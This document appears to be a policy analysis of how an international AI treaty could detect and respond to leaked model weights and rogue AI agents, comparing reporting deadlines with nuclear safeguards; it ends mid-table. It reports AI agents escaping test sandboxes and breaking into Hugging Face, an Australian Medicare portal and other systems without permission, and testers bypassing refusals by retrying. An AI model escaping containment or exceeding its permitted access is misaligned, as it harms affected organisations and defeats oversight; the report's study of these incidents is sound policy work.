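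If the lag is about six months, a leak would give the world roughly six months less to prepare. AISI sees the lag as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Open models can help defenders too. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in 2026, closed models' built-in restrictions blocked the company's requests for help, so it used an open GLM model instead.

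The opposing view is that a model's rank matters less than what it can do. A model that can break into a hospital's network this year can still do so in three years, even if many better models have appeared, unless somebody has updated the system. Large companies may fix a weakness within weeks, but a small clinic may never fix it.

The safeguards don't survive a leak either. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this when the model runs on somebody else's computer. Because the developer loses these options for good, AISI calls the release of a dangerous open model a "persistent and irreversible" risk. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which holders of the weights can often reverse with further training. Retraining isn't always necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open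 model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. CAISI likewise concludes that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

A test from December 2026 gives an idea of what a model leaked today could do. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI's safeguards were off during the test, as they would be for a thief who had removed them.

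The result does not mean that the models could break into any company. No human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The systems also had no updates from September 2026 or later, so defenders may already have closed some of the gaps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to review their risk assessments.

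For hacking, the view that a leak does temporary damage has reasonable support at present. But that view holds only if other developers keep publishing better models, which an AI agreement might stop. Developers who kept to the MIRI draft's limit might need six to 15 years to match a model of Grok 4's scale, depending on how fast training methods improved. A leaked model of that scale would then stay ahead of theirs for years instead of months, and for longer under a stricter agreement.

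The argument about defences also depends on the danger. A software company can update millions of computers overnight, but nobody can immunise millions of people against a new virus that quickly. On the other hand, making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, an obstacle that hackers do not face.

### What a treaty body could still do

Once weights are public, the most urgent task is to warn those who may need to defend themselves. The emergency notice under the Cartagena Protocol would be a good template, since a government has to send it before anyone has established a breach. A similar notice for leaked weights might include what the model could do in tests, when the leak happened, how much memory the model needs and which weaknesses defenders should repair first.

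The necessary testing can be quick. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before the model's weights did, although the developer had planned to publish the weights only eleven days after launching the model. If weights leaked from a closed developer, the warning could go out even sooner, because the developer would normally have test results already.

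The notice could also include a hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that hosting sites could recognise and block exact copies. A determined distributor could evade the block by changing a single weight, which produces a different hash. After a secret theft, the treaty body might warn only other governments, because a public notice could reveal how somebody discovered it.

Establishing responsibility is less urgent. Once the weights are public, a committee can take a year to reach its finding with little loss, provided that someone has closed the gap through which they leaked. The committee would have to find out who took the weights, which may be impossible if the evidence comes from intelligence agencies that will not share it. It should be easier to establish whether the developer had protected them properly. The two senators gave Meta nine days to say how many researchers had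 received LLaMA, how it had chosen them and what it had done to prevent redistribution. A treaty committee could put similar questions to a government, though it might allow more time for a reply.

The committee could then demand better security, which would protect future models but not the leaked one. It might require the developer to give fewer people access to the weights and to slow the data centre's outgoing connections. The treaty body could enforce this with a suspension like Greece's under Kyoto, withholding approval for new training runs until inspectors had confirmed the improvements. It could lift the suspension quickly if it had made a mistake.

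Such a penalty may discourage developers from reporting thefts, a problem that Kyoto's penalty did not have to the same degree. The developer may be the only one who knows about a theft, and may stay silent if reporting it means losing months of work. The treaty body would probably learn of more thefts if it offered help to developers that reported them promptly and suspended only those that hid a theft or refused to fix their security.

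## The unauthorized AI agent actions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into computer systems that they had no permission to enter. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and running programs, with little human supervision. The dates of these incidents indicate how long it can take to notice an act, trace it and tell those affected. They provide no evidence about how long a treaty body takes to decide a case, because no international agreement was in force for the agents' actions to breach and no treaty body had to rule on them.

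| Incident | Act | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Independent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 19 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 26 August |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Recommendations only, 10 November |
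| Test incidents (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |
| Gemini incidents (Google) | May | By September | Unclear | September | Unclear |

A treaty body would probably face longer delays than these. OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend the break-ins and eventually disclosed them, while a government that secretly trained a forbidden model would try to keep it hidden. The table also leaves out undiscovered incidents.

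In another respect, the comparison is too pessimistic. The agents' actions were brief events among an enormous number of tests, and the developers did not know about them at first. A forbidden training run, by contrast, occupies many chips for days or months, and the people running it do so knowingly. The incidents are closer to an accidental release, like the escaped grass in Oregon, than to deliberate cheating.

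### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

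Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent was responsible, but apparently not whose. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Tracing the attack to its source took nine days from its start. By comparison, scientists took about a year after the first published evidence of new CFC-11 emissions to trace them to a region of China, partly because nobody there had come forward.

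On 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own. By comparison, Kyoto's enforcement branch took 108 days to decide the Greek case. Outsiders can evidently examine an AI incident quickly when the company involved opens its records. But a treaty body with 25 days to decide, as in the example of the six-week training run, would have had to act before any of these reports came out.

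The longest delay came before the attack. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team at OpenAI noticed. The company had 46 days in which tighter controls might have prevented the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", though only with the benefit of hindsight. That qualification is partly fair, since a laboratory that tests hacking skills must see a lot of odd behaviour that leads to nothing. But a model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated test is a serious failure, whatever it does next.

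No treaty procedure, however fast, could have used those 46 days, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about the signs.

### The Medicare portal

The second OpenAI case took much longer to come out. An agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

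| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to a record by OpenAI's security team | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to the agency in charge | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first person reading it | 35.5 hours |
| From the reading to the portal going offline | 4 days |

OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the break-in. The often-quoted figure of 84 days mixes time zones by counting from 18 June in the United States to 10 September in Australia. Detection time ends only when another party learns of a breach, so it includes all 83 days plus the day and a half before anyone read the email. Discovery within OpenAI took the longest, followed by the company's silence afterwards.

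The discovery also depended on luck. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing in July, OpenAI might not have begun that review. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email.

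Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day, with around 7,000 dedicated chips reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Most developers and many governments could not afford a search on that scale, and a treaty's inspectors would need access to the same records to attempt one.

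Kwon said OpenAI delayed after the discovery because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The ozone committee moves slowly for a similar reason, and by asking questions it cleared several countries that had only made mistakes in their data. But the committee is preparing a formal finding, whereas OpenAI only needed to send a warning, which it could have corrected a week later. Kwon now accepts that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

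Anyone else could have found the same weakness in the portal during the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The 29 days were roughly 70 times as long as that.

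Australia lost some time too. OpenAI had written to an address where the public reports security problems, and the agency rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email. The agency's head of cyber security also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The government had reasons to keep quiet while its staff checked the system, but an AI treaty could face the same problem if the injured government preferred to handle a breach privately.

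Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. His government then held a rapid review, and the agency that ran the portal took part in it. On 10 November, 144 days after the break-in, the government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Most of the detailed timeline became public only because a senator asked for the correspondence.

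### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. The earliest incident was therefore 91 to 120 days old. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that Anthropic had also reviewed its old tests. If so, discovery was probably the slowest stage here as well, but the dates alone do not prove it. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

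The incidents involving Google's Gemini models occurred in May and were confirmed in September, three to five months later. It is not clear how much of that time passed before Google knew of them.

### What could be repaired

Most of the known damage appears repairable. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its passwords. It could not undo the copying of its private code, but OpenAI held the copies, had admitted the attack, and had strong reason to delete them. If the agents had posted the code publicly, deleting OpenAI's copies would have achieved little.

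In the Medicare case, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. The government could close the weakness by taking the portal offline, and the exposed non-public statistics were hardly sensitive enough to cause lasting harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, harmful software from a model ran on 15 systems. The owners could remove it, but they would still need to check whether any data had left the systems.

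These outcomes depended more on what the agents happened to take than on how quickly anyone responded. If an agent had copied patient records and passed them on, or published a dangerous model's weights, it would have done permanent harm on the first day. The lag in the Medicare case would then have left Australia almost three months late in warning patients or defending other systems.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

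Several laws and codes now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | The clock starts when the developer | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days |
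| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days |
| EU code: death of a person | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 10 days |
| EU code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 15 days |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Discovers the incident | 15 days |
| SB 53: imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the risk | 24 hours |
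| RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

All of these periods are far shorter than any in the environmental treaties, but each starts only once the developer knows something about the incident. If the rules had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the latest possible date, New York's 72 hours would have required a report by 57 days after the break-in, the EU's five days by day 59, and California's 15 days by day 69. OpenAI wrote on day 83. Even a duty to report within an hour would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

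In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed the victim one day after detecting the activity, which was sooner than most of these deadlines would have required but seven days after the attack had ended.

The rules might not have applied to the Medicare breach anyway. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The EU code has a broader category for cybersecurity breaches, but it is doubtful whether it covers an unreleased American model that broke into an Australian website. These reports also go to public authorities, which would still have to warn the victim. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament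 that notification was at their discretion.

Lawmakers could speed up discovery by requiring developers to check for incidents regularly. If a developer had to review its agents' activity every 14 days and report any incident within 72 hours of finding it, the authorities would learn of an incident within 17 days, provided the review caught it. Regular reviews might also cost less than OpenAI's search through months of old data.

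Another option is to count the reporting deadline from a near miss. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours that its models had reached the internet on 26 May, an authority would have known by 29 May, 43 days before the attack on Hugging Face. The British parliament's business committee published *Guardrails for growth*, its report on AI safety and security, on 18 November 2026. The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. But near misses are much more common than attacks, and an authority that received thousands of reports could overlook the important one, as OpenAI overlooked its own warnings.

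Australia is considering a combination of these measures. In a letter of 12 October, its parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). The inquiry's final report adds active risk monitoring and clear reporting deadlines. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the experts would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Such experts might have seen the signs in May, but OpenAI's own staff saw them and the attack still went ahead.

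The final report also recommends that regulators be barred from using certain mandatory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate on their own. This would give companies less reason to stay silent, a problem that also arises when weights are stolen. The protection could be too generous if a company used a prompt report to excuse careless testing, so the proposal depends heavily on whether regulators have the staff to find evidence independently.

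Australia has not yet decided the length of its reporting deadline. The rapid review asked the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the government accepted all 18 recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue, but the government does not plan to introduce the necessary bill until 2027.

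### The channel between Washington and Beijing

National rules would alert one government to an incident. A planned channel between the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, is supposed to let them warn each other. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 September that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later, after a meeting between presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

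Neither government explained at the time what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, as the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet notes in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. On 10 November Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that it was under development. There is no public sign that either government has used it.

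The governments have yet to choose the threshold that would determine whether the incidents of 2026 would have qualified. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Under that threshold, the Medicare breach would have qualified if the portal had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. None of the year's known incidents came close to causing harm that serious.

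A low threshold would produce earlier and more frequent warnings, but each could reveal something about a country's unreleased models or weaknesses in its systems. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. A high threshold would avoid most of these disclosures, but the first message might arrive after the harm had occurred.

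Triolo also points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A hotline can carry a message within minutes, but Washington could not have warned anyone about the Medicare breach before OpenAI discovered it. As with the emergency notice under the Cartagena Protocol, neither side has to wait for a finding. The government of the country where the incident began would also still decide whether it was serious enough to mention.

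## Nuclear safeguards and their detection deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, already bases its inspectors' deadlines on how long a government would need to turn diverted uranium or plutonium into parts for a bomb. The agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons use these materials only for peaceful purposes. Most countries accept these checks, known as safeguards, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

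### From conversion time to inspection dates

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. This excludes the time needed to transport the material to the workshop and assemble the bomb. The IAEA's estimates are cautious because it assumes that a government has already built every facility it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts.

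The IAEA derives a detection goal from each conversion time, meaning the longest period that should pass before inspectors notice that material is missing:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound such as an oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
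| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Irradiated fuel has been inside a reactor and is so radioactive that workers must extract its plutonium behind heavy shielding. Low-enriched uranium, the fuel of most nuclear power stations, needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it.

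The goals determine how often inspectors come. A store with enough unirradiated plutonium for a bomb must be checked about once a month, spent fuel about four times a year, and low-enriched uranium once a year. Enough for a bomb means roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Cameras and seals help cover the time between visits. The IAEA may accept longer intervals in a country where it has concluded there are no undeclared nuclear activities, since a secret conversion plant is then unlikely.

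Even monthly checks can come too late. If a government removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection, it could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. In terms of the timing condition, detection alone could take all the time before the point of no return, leaving none for a finding or a response. The IAEA's approach is still defensible, because few governments would have everything ready in advance and assembling the bomb takes more time. The prospect of discovery may also deter a government that could finish before anyone stopped it.

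### The same reasoning for a training run

An AI agreement could reserve time for the later steps by calculating the inspection interval as follows:

*longest interval = length of the breach − decision time − response time*

For the hypothetical six-week training run, allowing two weeks for a decision and one for the response would leave an inspection interval of 21 days. If the interval instead matched the length of the run, as the IAEA's roughly matches conversion time, it would be 42 days, and inspectors might arrive just as the run ended.

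The IAEA's practice of sorting material by how close it is to a weapon also works for chips. With the same three weeks reserved for a decision and a response, the intervals for the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would be:

| Starting point | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage, with no data centre | About 122 days | 101 days |
| 1,000 connected H100 chips | 29 days | 8 days |
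| 100,000 connected H100 chips | 7 hours | None |

The first row uses the fastest known construction time and ignores the short run that would follow. In the last row, inspectors could not visit often enough, so the data centre would need permanent monitoring or limited connections between its chips. Such limits would work somewhat like the radioactivity of spent fuel, which adds months of conspicuous work to making a bomb but does not make it impossible.

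Permanent monitoring would take many more inspectors. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) quotes IAEA head Rafael Grossi as saying the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. That is about ten days per location. Keeping one inspector all year at each of the 86 data centre sites in Epoch AI's database would take about 31,400 days, more than twice the IAEA's total. The monitoring would still be cheap compared with building the data centres.

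More frequent checks would also produce more false alarms. In its statistical tests for missing material, the IAEA usually accepts a false alarm probability of at most 5%. At that rate, a daily test of computing records would wrongly flag an honest data centre about 18 times a year. A daily test would have to be much more accurate, or inspectors would need a way to resolve most alarms within hours.

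### North Korea's refusal

North Korea opened its main nuclear sites to inspectors in 1992 and claimed to have separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times and might be hiding some of the plutonium. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones, at two sites that seemed to contain waste from plutonium separation. North Korea refused and announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

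The Board found North Korea in breach 51 days after the inspection was requested, less than half the time Kyoto's enforcement branch took in Greece's case. The Board could move quickly because it did not have to establish how much plutonium was missing. Refusing the inspection was itself a breach, and nobody disputed that North Korea had refused. An AI agreement could use the same rule, so that a government that kept inspectors out of a data centre would be in breach however it was using the chips.

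In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its main reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past plutonium production. That October, it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until it collapsed in late 2002. North Korea then expelled them, left the NPT and tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, 13 and a half years after the finding. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme five days after the test.

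The early finding may have helped bring about the eight-year freeze, which was valuable because the reactor made no plutonium during that time. But the freeze depended on what the United States could offer and threaten. A finding in 20 days instead of 51 would not have made China more willing to support sanctions or North Korea more willing to give up its programme.

### Two findings against Iran

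Iran's first case moved more slowly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of security agreements, describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, but the Board did not issue a formal finding until September 2005 and did not refer Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, according to MyJoyOnline. The first UN sanctions followed that December, 52 months after the exposure.

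During much of this time, Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend uranium enrichment, so the Board's patience had some benefit. When Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005, the Board made its finding less than two months later, which suggests that it could have acted earlier if it had wanted to.

The second finding, on 12 June 2025, again concerned old activities. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had failed to give credible explanations since 2019. The Board noted in its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept unknown nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one of them until 2018 and then removed it. By 2025 the inspectors could not tell whether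 the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden elsewhere.

| Case | Time until the finding | From finding to referral | From referral to UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, from 1993 | 51 days after the inspection request | Same decision | 13.5 years |
| Iran, from 2002 | 37 months after exposure | 4 months | 10 months |
| Iran, from 2019 | About 6 years after the questions arose | 15 months | None by this route |

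Inspectors had much better information about Iran's declared uranium. They had measured a stock of 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% typical of weapons. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, about ten times the IAEA's 25-kilogram yardstick. Other governments knew about this stock as it grew, so better detection would not have solved the problem.

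On 13 June, the day after the finding, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. Israel must have prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding can hardly have caused it. But Iran had no chance to respond to the finding before the strikes. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants central to the programme, but the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium remains at one site.

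Inspectors have not verified the stock since. In November 2026, the United States, France, Germany and Britain said that the IAEA had lost track of it for about 18 months, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The detection goal for unirradiated, highly enriched uranium is one month. The conversion times assume that all the necessary facilities exist, so they may now be too short for Iran, but nobody outside the country can check what it has rebuilt.

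Each side blames the other for the lack of inspections. Grossi says that his staff have been ready for many months to return and that Iran is legally obliged to admit them. Iran, Russia and China say that inspections can fully resume only after the attacks and threats end and Iran receives guarantees against new ones. A second war has damaged more nuclear sites since February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In 2026 Iran has allowed inspections at only one site, the Bushehr power station.

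The Board also took 454 days to report its finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, although the IAEA's founding statute obliges it to report such findings. It postponed the report in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026. Britain and its three partners argued in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that these postponements had not improved Iran's cooperation. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions.

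Acting sooner might have had drawbacks too. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that after the Board passed a resolution in November 2025 demanding information and inspections, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspectors would return. But that agreement had brought little access, so it is hard to say how much the IAEA lost.

### Reversing the vote

The Security Council is unlikely to act on the Board's report, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) votes against it.

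The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had anticipated this problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the UN lifted its sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which included a "snapback" procedure for restoring the sanctions. As Just Security explains, any country in the deal could notify the Council that another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments. Within ten days the Council's president had to submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions returned.

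Under this procedure, a veto by France, Britain or the United States could restore the sanctions, while Russia and China could not prevent their return. The vote in September 2025 illustrates the difference:

| | Ordinary procedure | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the Council | Impose sanctions? | Continue the relief? |
| Votes in favour | 9, assuming members took the same sides | 4 |
| Votes against | 4, including Russia and China | 9, including France, Britain and the United States |
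| Result | No sanctions, because of the vetoes | Sanctions return |

France, Germany and Britain sent their notification on 28 August 2025. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) sets out their case that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit in the deal, was operating thousands of advanced centrifuges and had restricted inspections. On 19 September the Council rejected the president's draft by four votes to nine, with two abstentions. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months, by the same vote. The sanctions returned on 28 September at midnight GMT.

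The 30 days also gave Iran time to negotiate. The three European governments had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 10 September, Iran and the IAEA announced the inspection agreement that Iran later cancelled. The agreement set no deadlines, so the Europeans considered it insufficient.

The snapback was fast once triggered, but the three governments were slow to trigger it. France told the Council that Iran had been departing from the deal since 2019, six years earlier. The governments acted mainly because they were running out of time. The snapback procedure would expire on 18 October, and Russia would take over the Council's presidency at the start of that month and might obstruct the vote, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. An AI agreement with an automatic penalty could have the same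 weakness if triggering the penalty depended on governments that preferred to keep negotiating.

Russia, China and Iran consider the snapback void. They argue that the Europeans lost the right to use it by siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, by keeping some of their own sanctions and by skipping steps for settling the dispute. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, Britain's representative replied that resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant.

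The resolution's text supports the British position on what starts the 30 days. The objection about standing is more serious, since it would be odd if a government could break a deal and still enforce it against others. Most Council members accepted a related argument in 2020, when they rejected an American attempt to trigger snapback because the United States had left the deal. But the Europeans had not left, and the resolution has no provision that cancels a participant's right to notify if it breaches the deal itself.

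The dispute has continued since the sanctions returned. Iran says that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and lost all legal effect (Global Issues, *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place*, 2025). Britain says that six earlier resolutions are in force again. Russia and China blocked the Council's work programme for March 2026 over the issue, and in June the United States accused two members of holding up a report from the sanctions committee. The Council had to vote on whether to discuss Iran before meetings in June and October. Each time, 11 members voted in favour and Russia and China voted against.

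Each government has to enforce UN sanctions within its own territory. If China, Iran's largest trading partner, regards them as void, the reversed vote has restored the rules but not the joint pressure behind them.

The parties to an AI treaty can also decide in advance what happens if they cannot agree. They might specify, for example, that a violator's permission to buy new chips lapses unless a majority votes to keep it. They should also specify whether a government that has itself broken the agreement may start the process, which can matter a great deal, as the Iranian case shows. Thirty days would be too long for the six-week example, which leaves 25 days to decide, but the parties could choose a shorter period. The penalty would still have to take effect during the run, and cutting off future chips would not stop those already installed.

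### What inspectors can weigh

The IAEA's main method is bookkeeping. Inspectors start with the amount of material a plant had, add what it received, subtract what it shipped and compare the result with what they measure. A theft of 25 kilograms of uranium would leave the plant 25 kilograms short. The same check would not reveal a theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

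Chips are a better counterpart to uranium, because a violator who needs 1,000 more has to buy, steal or make them. But the amount of uranium in a sealed container hardly changes, while a chip can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next. An inspector who finds every chip in its place therefore knows that nobody has removed any, but not how they have been used.

Recovering nuclear material also does more to restore the earlier situation than recovering a copy of an AI model. If inspectors find 8 kilograms of missing plutonium and put it back under seal before anyone has built a bomb, the violator would need another 8 kilograms to try again. A violator who loses one copy of a model may have kept others.

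Another advantage of the nuclear deadlines is that they rarely need revision. The 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary list the same conversion times. An AI treaty would have to shorten its inspection intervals regularly if the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by a factor of three each year. Wasil and colleagues likewise conclude that AI institutions would need enough technical expertise to adapt quickly, but they leave how to respond to confirmed violations for future research.

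## A draft AI agreement with deadlines in hours and days

The IAEA's detection goals determine how often inspectors look, but not how soon an accused government must answer or the Board must decide. The draft AI agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets deadlines for some of these later steps. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the agreement's governing body calls an inspection, the government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

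The later versions keep these terms. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats the compute thresholds and the five-day deadline, and the version Scher and colleagues published at a conference that July has the same thresholds.

### What a government can complain about

The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, forbids new runs above 10^24, and limits post-training, which is further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these, so an agreement could no longer stop people from using them, but it could still forbid major changes to them.

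The post-training limit leaves the least time for a response. A violator with 1,000 H100 chips who started from a downloaded model would exceed it in about three days, while training a new model past the higher limit would take 29 days.

The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A government could not defend itself by claiming it only wanted a better translation program. This should make decisions considerably faster, because intentions are hard to prove, while the number of operations is at least in principle a matter of fact. Developers of medical software or self-driving cars can get exemptions, but they have to ask beforehand.

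Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council makes the political decisions, and its first members are the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, tracks chips, coordinates inspections and collects information. The draft's dispute procedure follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own Executive Council. Side by side, the deadlines are:

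| Step | Draft AI agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
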